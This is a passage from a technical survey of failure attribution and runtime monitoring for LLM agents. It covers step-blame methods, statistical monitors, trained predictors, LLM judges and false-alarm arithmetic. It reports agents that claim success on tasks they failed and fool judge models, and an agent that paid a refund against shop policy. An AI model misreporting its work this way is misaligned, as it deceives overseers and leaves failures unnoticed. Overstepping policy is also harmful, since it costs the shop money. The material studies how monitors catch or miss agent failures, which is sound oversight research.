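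adjusted scoreᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Sᵢ is step i's own suspicion score. Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each depends on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much Bᵢ counts. SOAP estimates the dependence by running the trace through an open model and measuring the model's attention to step i as it processes each later step. With Qwen3.5-9B as that model, SOAP found the decisive step in 48% of Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 34% of its hand-crafted ones.

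*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly maps how the steps of a run depend on each other. A language model works out the rules that connect messages, such as which result belongs to which tool request, and ordinary code applies them. The model then adds a link wherever a later step uses information from an earlier one. It marks suspicious steps, follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

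In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film earnings at step 12, and another agent compared two rankings at step 16. The answer at step 19 was that the rankings shared five films, but the correct number was six. The table from step 12 included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison at step 16. In the refund trace, the same approach would connect the policy search, the 60-day limit and the payment.

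ReCast, by Jin and colleagues, records the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B as it reads a trace, and trains a small network to rank the steps. The next table compares DeFA and ReCast with simpler prompts to an LLM judge. TraceElephant is Chen and colleagues' benchmark of full traces. The DeFA tests used three recent models, while the simpler prompts in the ReCast rows used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Runs | Simple prompts: correct step | Specialised method: correct step |
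|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, both subsets | 184 | 15–38% | DeFA, 49–53% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 124 | 27–32% | ReCast, 45% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 18–19% | ReCast, 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 85 | 15–29% | ReCast, 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 90 | 8–16% | ReCast, 27% |
| Who&When Pro, selected text runs | 300 | 64–72% | DeFA, 76–80% |
| Who&When Pro, text test set | 1,251 | 33–64% | ReCast, 91% |

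Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. On Who&When Pro, a judge that read the whole trace at once scored 33% in Jin and colleagues' tests but about 70% in Deng and colleagues'. The two groups used different models and samples, and Deng and colleagues accepted any of several correct answers where the benchmark allowed it.

The advantage of the specialised methods also shrinks when an approximate answer is enough. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled step in 72% of Who&When runs, and a single prompt containing the whole trace did so in 69%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did slightly better than DeFA. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps may gain little from the more complex method. However, a margin of three steps is generous, because the algorithm-generated runs average fewer than nine steps.

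Running the agent again can help confirm that a suspected step caused the failure. Chen and colleagues let one method restart a run from a chosen point and test a correction, which raised its step accuracy from 30% to 33%. To use this method on the refund agent, the shop would need a saved state to restart from and a test copy of the payment service.

### Injected errors

Labelling failures by hand is slow. *CatchBench* (2026), which reviews these benchmarks, lists two collections that people labelled by hand, with only 200 and 204 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue, so the faulty step is already known.

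But the injection itself can leave detectable traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words in each step. It could not compare steps, so it could not have detected a mismatch like the one between spans C and D. Yet using only the reasoning text, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs of the agent system ALFAgent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another, smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 59% of the ALFAgent runs.

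ALFAgent's runs contained a second clue to the faulty step. The system recorded no reasoning after the injected error, so the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. They then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without changing the error. The smaller model's accuracy fell by at least 97 percentage points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points, so they had mostly relied on other information.

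On another benchmark, AFTraj, the same approach, a word classifier, found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of the errors agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of failures came largely from different kinds of task, but it is a reason for caution about ReCast's 91% on Who&When Pro, where the method was trained on runs from the same benchmark. On Who&When and TraceElephant, where it was trained on other data, it scored between 27% and 45%.

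### The last-step problem

Naagarajan and Streif identified a more basic weakness. On some tests, a rule that never reads the trace can beat every method. They built the SILENT-Bench corpus from τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. For each failed run, they replayed the agent's actions on a fresh database and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the correct state. They labeled an action the decisive step if it made this impossible.

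In the main set of 596 failures, only 66, or 11%, had such a step. In most of the others, the agent left the task unfinished. In one typical run, it looked up the customer's details and then transferred her to a human without changing the reservation. The goal was still reachable, so no action had ruined the run. By convention, the label in these cases marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

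Naagarajan and Streif tested attribution on a second set of 257 failures, divided into five groups by agent and type of customer. In three groups, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In the other two, where agents took harmful actions more often, it was right 15% and 41% of the time. In a further test on 38 failures with a step confirmed by replay, the best fixed-position rule scored 44%, about the same as random guessing (42.5%). The high scores therefore come mainly from the labelling convention.

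A mismatch in definitions also explains part of the judges' poor results. GPT-4o tended to choose an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained the convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% in one group and from 5% to 31% in another, but it still did not beat the last-step rule in either group.

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varies widely between agents and tasks. Most of the agents in SILENT-Bench were small, older models, and the agent used for the main set succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. When Naagarajan and Streif applied a similar test to GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-bench, they confirmed a decisive step in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures. For a coding agent, the figure was 8%. Builders should therefore measure this share on their own system's failures before using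 attribution.

### Measuring the gain over a fixed rule

To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's *positional lift*:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Acc(f) is the share of runs in which method f names the right step. A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules: always name the first step, the middle step or the last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and measured on the other half, and this is repeated over many random divisions. A significance test checks whether the gain could be due to chance, with an adjustment for the number of comparisons. In the group where the last-step rule scored 88%, the paper's own method scored 53%, so its lift was −0.35. A positive lift shows that a method uses information beyond these three positions. A negative lift shows only that the method failed to beat the best rule, and the method may still have used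 the run's content.

The researchers applied this correction to 30 combinations of method and benchmark. Six showed a reliable gain, all of them using LLM judges to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. None of the methods they ran on agent traces showed one. Because they could not run several of the specialised systems, they also compared the published results on Who&When with the best fixed-position rule.

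| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Reliable gain? | Hand-crafted runs | Reliable gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-position rule | 15.9% | | 12.1% | |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | Yes | 27.6% | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | Yes | 20.7% | No |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | Yes | 17.2% | No |
| CHIEF | Not included | | 29.3% | Yes |
| Best original Who&When result | 25.4% | No | 8.6% | No |

RAFFLES uses a language model to reason about possible faults, CHIEF builds a graph of causes, and CORRECT retrieves descriptions of known error patterns. *AgenTracer* trains a small specialised model on failures produced by injecting errors and by replaying runs with corrections. On the algorithm-generated runs, RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT also beat the tougher baseline of always choosing the second step, which scores 26%, but the best original Who&When result does not.

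The hand-crafted results are less certain because there are only 58 runs, and published scores can depend heavily on the model a method uses. CHIEF scored 29% on these runs, but 24% when Jin and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It scored 15% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and withheld the correct answer to the task.

DeFA and ReCast were not in the comparison. ReCast's scores of 45% and 33% on the two subsets are about 20 percentage points above the strongest fixed-position rules Naagarajan and Streif tried, so it probably has a real advantage there. Its comparison with simple rules on Who&When Pro is less informative. Jin and colleagues report that always choosing the first step scores 7%, but in 52% of the smolagents runs the error is in the last step. These runs make up about half of the benchmark's text runs, so always choosing the last step would be right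 at least 27% of the time.

### Whether a judge can recognise a failed run

Before anyone can look for the decisive step, they need to know that a run has failed. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether a language model could recognise failed runs by giving Mistral-Small-24B the full transcripts of the 660 runs in their main set, without examples or further training. It labelled 99% of the runs as failures, although 64 had succeeded. They also ranked the runs by the model's probability of failure and calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. The AUROC was 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ranking the runs by their number of steps gave 0.716.

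Success depended on the final state of the database, which the judge could not inspect, and a successful run could end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. The test also used only one model and one prompt. A judge that can compare the database with the task's requirements might do much better.

The best individual signal, with an AUROC of 0.787, was how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs. Measuring this requires access to the inside of the model. A monitor that combined this signal with tool errors and the wording of the transcript caught 63% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. When failures are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms. If 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of the flags would be correct, and if 1% fail, only 6% would be. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to choose which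 runs people review first.

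## Detecting errors during a run

To prevent a wrong refund, a shop has to notice the mistake before step 8, using only the earlier steps. Four kinds of detector can look for it, ranging in cost from a few lines of ordinary code to a call to a large language model after every step.

| Detector | What it reads | What it computes | Extra cost per step | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
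| Fixed check | A tool call, its result or a count of steps | Whether a written rule holds | Almost none, or an extra query | Errors that no rule covers |
| Statistical monitor | Measurements of each step, such as its length and delay | How far the run departs from healthy runs | About a millisecond | Wrong content in a normal-looking step |
| Trained predictor | The steps so far | The risk that the run will fail | A small network or a small language model | Failures unlike those in its training data |
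| LLM judge | The text of the steps so far | A verdict or a probability | A call to a large language model | Wrong results with nothing to compare them to |

### Fixed checks

The simplest checks test the form of tool calls and their results. A harness can confirm that a call names a real tool and includes an order number, and that the result has the expected fields. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check that each tool result had a form its tool could return. This check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs with deliberately corrupted tool results and 44% of runs with injected loops, nearly always within one step. It caught no other type of injected failure.

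Other checks confirm that an action had the intended effect. After step 8, the harness can query the payment service to confirm that the order has exactly one refund, for $80. A completion check does the same for the whole task, which matters because the agent loop ends whenever the model stops calling tools, even if the task is unfinished. Even a crude completion check can help. One of Dubey's tests only whether the final step is empty or contains nothing but a tool call. In 30 runs, it caught all seven in which the agent had stopped early without reporting a failure, and it raised no false alarms.

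Some wrong results look perfectly normal, so the harness has to query the tool again to expose them. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied services that ignore part of a request and still report success. Their main check uses a rule that any correct database must satisfy. If N is the number of records that match a search, then for any two conditions A and B

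N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

A harness can check whether a service applies a filter by requesting three counts: the items that match the filter, the items that don't, and all items. The first two should add up to the third. If a customer has 40 orders, three of them for headphones, a correct service returns 3, 37 and 40, while a service that ignores the product filter returns 40 every time. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services and found that 11 returned wrong results without reporting an error for at least one plausible mistake in a request, with counts up to 691 times too large. Agents running on seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with such faults. When the harness withheld every count that failed the check, the rate of wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then said that they could not determine the answer.

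A harness can also learn rules from past results, for example that a field is always positive, but a learned rule may be wrong. Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate of a rule that held in n clean examples as 1/(n + 2). Their harness withholds a result that breaks a learned rule only if this rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean examples. With fewer, the harness only adds a warning.

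Company policy is another source of rules. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, wrote five for retail agents after inspecting failed runs. One allows refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card, the rule that the agent with the $989.70 tablet ignored. Among 359 runs, they found violations in only 19 of the 94 failures, and in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes.

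The tool in the refund trace took the time limit from the agent. A rule to catch the misread refund policy has to look up the limit itself.

A harness can catch loops by comparing each tool call with earlier ones. A rule that counts consecutive empty results would also catch the refund agent's reworded searches. In Dubey's tests, a loop detector ended all five looping runs at 10 steps instead of 30. At the token counts assumed earlier for the refund agent, the same reduction in steps would cut total input from 277,500 tokens to 42,500.

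Limits on steps and spending stop loops that other checks miss, but the right limit depends on the task. In the τ-bench runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the number of steps predicted failure fairly well for airline agents (AUROC 0.769) but poorly for retail agents (0.585). Many of those agents failed by giving up, which can happen without repetition, and a detector of repeated behaviour reached an AUROC of only 0.670.

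### Statistical monitors and the CUSUM rule

A statistical monitor learns what healthy runs look like and flags departures from them, so it needs no examples of failure. Dubey's main monitor turns each step into 43 numbers: 32 represent the text, four measure the model's uncertainty about its own words, and seven describe things such as the tool, the delay and any error. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the prediction error measures how surprising that step is.

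One surprising step may mean little, while a series of slightly odd steps may mean a lot. The monitor therefore adds up the surprise using CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a rule from 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t, measured in standard deviations from the healthy average, and S₀ is 0. The allowance k is how much surprise the monitor tolerates at each step. Normal steps pull the sum back towards zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. In this example, k is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and the refund agent starts rewording its search at step 5.

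| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise z | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes at step 9, although every step is less than two standard deviations above average. A lower threshold would catch the loop sooner but raise more false alarms. Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the uncertainty and the other measurements, and raises an alarm when any sum passes the threshold. With a single sum, 39 normal measurements could mask unusual values in four uncertainty measurements.

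Dubey tested these methods on 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the nine sets of runs with a breakdown by type of failure, the monitor caught 48–100% of loops and 17–100% of cascading tool errors. It did worst when the agent's behaviour stayed normal but the content was wrong, catching at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. Adding measurements of the content, such as how well a result matched the query, raised detection of such failures from 28% to 59%.

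CUSUM also needs several steps after an error to detect it reliably. Dubey's CUSUM monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor with no memory of earlier steps when the run continued for at least nine steps after the error, but only 9 points more when it ended within three. Many real runs end soon after the error, including 61% of the failed runs in AFTraj, a collection of multi-agent runs, which ended within three steps. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj.

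Changing the agent's model can make the monitor useless until the builder recalibrates it. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. Recalibrating takes under two seconds, but the builder first has to collect healthy runs from the new model. The monitor also flagged 36% of healthy runs at a high sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, even with a threshold set for that temperature.

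### Fixed checks and a monitor on the same runs

Dubey also compared the monitor with fixed checks on tasks where the agent had to report a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received. Another tested whether the agent had made every required tool call.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 |
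| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 (17%) |

The comparison favours the checks because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in this same set. A fairer test used 120 later runs on new tasks of the same kind, with the checks unchanged. Recalculating the total caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 sound runs. Even with no false alarms in the 127 sound runs across both sets, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%.

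The type of task matters more than the sample size here. A program can recalculate a total, but no simple formula can verify a market analysis or a reply to an angry customer. The checks also rely on the tools returning correct data. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, a total calculated from that price will still pass the check.

### Predictors trained on partial runs

A company with thousands of finished runs can use them to train a model to recognise runs that are likely to fail. The company usually knows how each finished run ended but not where it went wrong, and most steps of a failed run show little sign of trouble. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to rate every turn of failed runs on five benchmarks. The models rated only 5–11% of turns as highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first such turn came 59–84%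 of the way through the run, depending on the benchmark.

PrefixGuard, the system built by Huang and colleagues, deals with this by predicting failure within a chosen number of further steps, the horizon H. For a training run of T steps, the label at step t is

pₜ = 1 if the run fails and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

In a failed 12-step run, steps 9 to 12 get the label 1 if the horizon is 3, and all 12 steps get it if the horizon is unlimited.

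Before training, a language model determines how to extract the tool, arguments, result and other fields from each step. From then on, the system uses only small, fast models. It converts the fields into weighted word counts and sorts each step into learned categories. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, then updates the estimated risk. Huang and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks with an alarm threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs. In the next table, lead is the share of a failed run that remained when the alarm came, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

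| Benchmark | Horizon | Failures flagged | Lead | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| | Unlimited | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 12% |
| | Unlimited | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| | Unlimited | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 10% |
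| | Unlimited | 88% | 62% | 11% |

An unlimited horizon gives much earlier alarms but catches fewer failures on three of the four benchmarks. The results may be worse on new tasks, because every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

The learned categories slightly reduce accuracy, but they make the warnings easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues use them to build a diagram in which each state has its own risk of failure, and an engineer can follow a run from state to state. The diagrams average 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and keep about 91% of the network's accuracy at ranking risky steps.

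*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs more computation. It trains a language model with 7 billion parameters to read the run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm identifying the faulty step and agent. For this purpose, the paper introduces AFTraj, a collection of about 2,300 runs on coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. The model first learned from pairs of partial runs that were identical except that one included the decisive step, so that it would switch from letting the run continue to raising an alarm at that step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for identifying a step close to the labelled one.

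| Measure on AFTraj | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step named exactly | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Sound runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |
| Exact-F1, which combines missed and misplaced alarms | 66.4 | 46.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from fewer false alarms. The 2.4% rate would probably be higher in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or drifted from the goal, and real agents often make such mistakes and recover. AFTraj also includes injected errors, which Xu and Gao found much easier to detect from wording alone than natural ones. On general agent tasks, the score was 48.7 against 41.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much smaller lead than in mathematics or coding.

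A builder with access to the agent's weights can score steps without training a monitor. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the probability of an action a in situation s under the finished model, π, and under an earlier version from before reinforcement learning, π₀:

score = log π(a | s) − log π₀(a | s)

A high score means that training made the action more likely, which suggests the action is good. In the paper's tests, these scores predicted failed runs better than an LLM judge did. The method needs the versions of the model from before and after training, which companies that sell closed models do not release.

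### Detecting a failure and warning of it

An alarm after step 9 correctly flags the bad refund run, but only an alarm before step 8 can stop the payment. Many common measures count both alarms equally. AUROC, for example, usually compares one score per run, regardless of which step produced it.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can have a near-perfect AUROC without giving any early warning. The paper covers language models that get stuck repeating the same text until they reach the length limit. A rule that raised an alarm only at the limit had an AUROC of about 0.999, because every looping response ended there and hardly any others did. But the alarm never came before a loop began, and it typically came about 3,000 tokens or more after.

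They then trained detectors on the models' internal activations and set them to flag 5% of healthy responses. On two of the three models, the first alarm came before the loop in 58–72% of the looping responses that the detectors flagged. On the third, that figure was only 26–39%, although the detectors eventually flagged nearly every loop. The experiment covered loops within one response, not loops of agent steps, but agent monitors also raise alarms late. One of the simpler detectors that Huang and colleagues compared with PrefixGuard flagged every failed run on three benchmarks, but with an average of only 4–8% of the run remaining.

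PrefixGuard measures an alarm's lead back from the end of the run, so even this measure doesn't quite suit the refund shop. An alarm after step 9 of 12 has a lead of 25% but still comes after the payment. With a horizon of 3, the training labels would also mark step 8 as safe. For an agent that takes irreversible actions, a better measure is how often the alarm comes before the first harmful action.

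### An LLM judge on every step

A judge can read the policy, the customer's message and the agent's reasoning, so it can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. It is also by far the most expensive detector. When Baidya and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a failure probability after every turn, it cost 1,103 to 3,749 times as much per decision as their own small predictor and took 31 to 106 times as long.

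Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44–65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. The statistical monitor caught every case of corruption in the same runs. A reader can tell from an agent's text that it has drifted, but corrupted data can look plausible and still be statistically unusual.

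Agents that sound confident also easily mislead judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families and looked for failures in which the agent claimed success. Five judge models, each given several prompts, tried to tell these failures from real successes, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. Regardless of the actual outcome, the judges were much more likely to believe a task was complete if the agent used phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". The near-useless judge on SILENT-Bench had a similar difficulty because it could not see the database either.

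A simple classifier that uses words and word pairs did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks not seen in training. However, it needs labelled runs to train on, and Advani tested it on finished runs, so it is a way to find silent failures afterwards rather than to prevent them.

The judges in these tests were mostly older or smaller models, and current ones may do better. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, also did poorly when Huang and colleagues asked it to predict failure within three steps without training for the task. On SkillsBench, it ranked risky steps no better than chance.

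Giving a judge better evidence can help more than giving it a better prompt. In the database experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judge that saw only the run had almost no effect. Even when the harness blocked every result the judge rejected, 70.8% of the answers were wrong. When the judge also saw the results of the extra database queries, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1%. With those results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

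### How false alarms add up

A detector that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it falsely flags a sound step with probability f, and the errors are independent, it flags a sound run of n steps at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False alarms per step | 12-step run | 50-step run | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | 99% |

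If false alarms are independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step flags about 39% of sound 50-step runs. Keeping that share at 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per step. However, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, because an unusual but harmless step stays in the judge's input. This clustering lowers the share of runs flagged, but a builder should measure by how much.

It is safer to set one threshold for the whole run. The builder collects successful runs, records the highest risk score that each one reached, and chooses a threshold that only the desired share of them exceeded. Huang and colleagues sort the n highest scores from low to high and place the threshold just above number

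⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of sound runs that the monitor may flag and the brackets mean rounding up. For WebArena they had 136 successful runs and an α of 10%, so the threshold was just above the 124th score, leaving 12 runs above it. The method keeps false alarms at or below α on average, provided that future runs resemble those in the sample. In the tests on τ²-Bench, the actual rate was between 11% and 13%.

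*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested a stopping rule without this adjustment. A judge estimated the probability of success after each step, and the rule stopped the run if the estimate fell below 0.4. On a question-answering benchmark, it stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded, whereas a builder might expect it to stop at most 40%.

Their method also gives a stronger guarantee, which covers the chance that the sample itself was unrepresentative. To be confident with probability 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is at most α, the builder needs at least

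n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

successful runs. For 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5%, that is 59 runs. For a rate of at most 1%, it is 299, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm. These are minimums, and more runs allow a lower threshold that catches more failures.

The choice of score matters as well as the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate how much more likely the judge's whole sequence of scores would be in a failed run than in a successful one, rather than looking only at the latest score. On the same benchmark, with up to 40% false alarms allowed, this method caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successful runs. A run-level threshold on the judge's raw scores caught only 36% of failures, but flagged fewer successful runs (12%).

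When failures are rare, most flags are again false alarms. If 5% of runs fail, only about one in seven flags from Dubey's monitor would be correct.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

It makes sense to run fixed checks first because they cost almost nothing and raise few false alarms. Deciding when to call the judge is harder. One option is to call it only when a statistical monitor flags a step. Dubey simulated this arrangement on artificial data and compared it with judging every step. With an assumed judge that detected 90% of failures, the arrangement used about 8% as many calls and caught 82% as many failures. With the detection and false-alarm rates measured for the real judge, it used 6% as many calls but caught 43% as many failures.

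A judge that reviews only flagged steps cannot catch anything the monitor misses. The next table combines Dubey's rates for the monitor and the judge, assuming the two make errors independently. The rates come from different sets of runs, so the results are only illustrative.

| When the system raises an alarm | Failures caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the run | 54% | 17% |
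| Judge flags the run | 55% | 5% |
| Both flag the run | 30% | 1% |
| Either flags the run | 79% | 22% |

Requiring both the monitor and the judge to raise a flag nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most failures. Accepting a flag from either catches the most failures, but the judge then has to review every run. A compromise is to call the judge when the monitor raises a flag and before any action that is hard to undo.

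In the refund run, that takes two scheduled calls, before steps 8 and 11, instead of twelve. Before step 8, the harness can look up the delivery date and the returns limit and give both to the judge along with the agent's reasoning. With those two facts, a fixed rule could reject this refund without a judge. The judge is more useful when the policy needs interpretation, for example if the customer says the headphones arrived broken and the limit for faulty goods is different.

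## Deciding whether to interrupt the agent

Interrupting an agent can make the result worse even when the monitor has correctly detected an error. The agent might have corrected the error itself a step or two later. The interruption may also cause a run to fail that would have succeeded, because whatever the system adds to the model's input influences every later choice. The right decision depends on how the run would end with and without an interruption, but an ordinary run shows only one of these outcomes.

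### When interruptions raise the success rate

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule from running the same N tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with a monitor that can interrupt it. Each task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with interruptions | Succeeds with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without them | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds without them | B (disrupted) | D |

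Interruptions change the success rate by (C − B)/N. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failing runs that interruptions recover, and d the share of successful runs that they disrupt. (This r covers both detection and repair, unlike the r in the earlier formula for step reliability.) Then C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

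Interruptions help only when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which means

p > d / (r + d)

The next table shows the rule applied to the same agent, Qwen-3-8B, on two benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, and HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts. The ALFWorld figures come from a pilot of 50 tasks, and the HotPotQA figures come from one pass through 100 questions.

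| | ALFWorld | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without interruptions, p | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Failing runs recovered, r | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Successful runs disrupted, d | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Threshold, d/(r + d) | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Change in success | +4.5 points | −4 points |

On ALFWorld, the interruptions helped even though they disrupted more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, because there were so few of those runs. On HotPotQA, they disrupted only 19% of such runs, but these losses outweighed the recoveries. A monitor can therefore become harmful as the agent improves. If a better model cut the ALFWorld failure rate to 60% while r and d stayed the same, the interruptions would lower the success rate by 15 points.

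A better monitor flags more of the failing runs and fewer of the successful ones, but it doesn't change how the agent reacts to an interruption. Suppose the refund agent fails in 5% of runs, and its monitor flags 54% of failing runs and 17% of successful ones, the rates Dubey measured for the statistical monitor. If interruptions save half of the flagged failing runs, then r, the share of all failing runs saved, is 0.27. For the monitor to help, d, the share of all successful runs spoiled, must stay below 0.014. Interruptions can therefore spoil no more than about one in twelve of the successful runs that the monitor flags.

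### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict from each step whether a run would fail. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. They connected it to three agents and let it interrupt up to three times per run. In one version, the system undid the latest action and let the agent try again. In the other, the system let the action go ahead and warned the agent that the action might lead to failure. They tested each version with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for a total of four variants.

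| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone | Success with interruptions, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
| GAIA (30 assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9–15% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23–31% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12–17% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
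| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best variant, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld (p = 0.014). That is less than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect, and the researchers treat it as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size.

The damage came from very early interruptions. In every disrupted run analysed, the agent would have succeeded within two steps if left alone. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, one agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

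Waiting longer before interrupting does not always help. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 53% of the time when interruptions were allowed only after step 5. This was close to the 54% from the best setting of the critic's threshold, but below the 57% it achieved without the critic. On ALFWorld, a similar restriction removed the benefit of interrupting. Undoing actions late in the run gave a success rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.9% when the critic could interrupt at any time.

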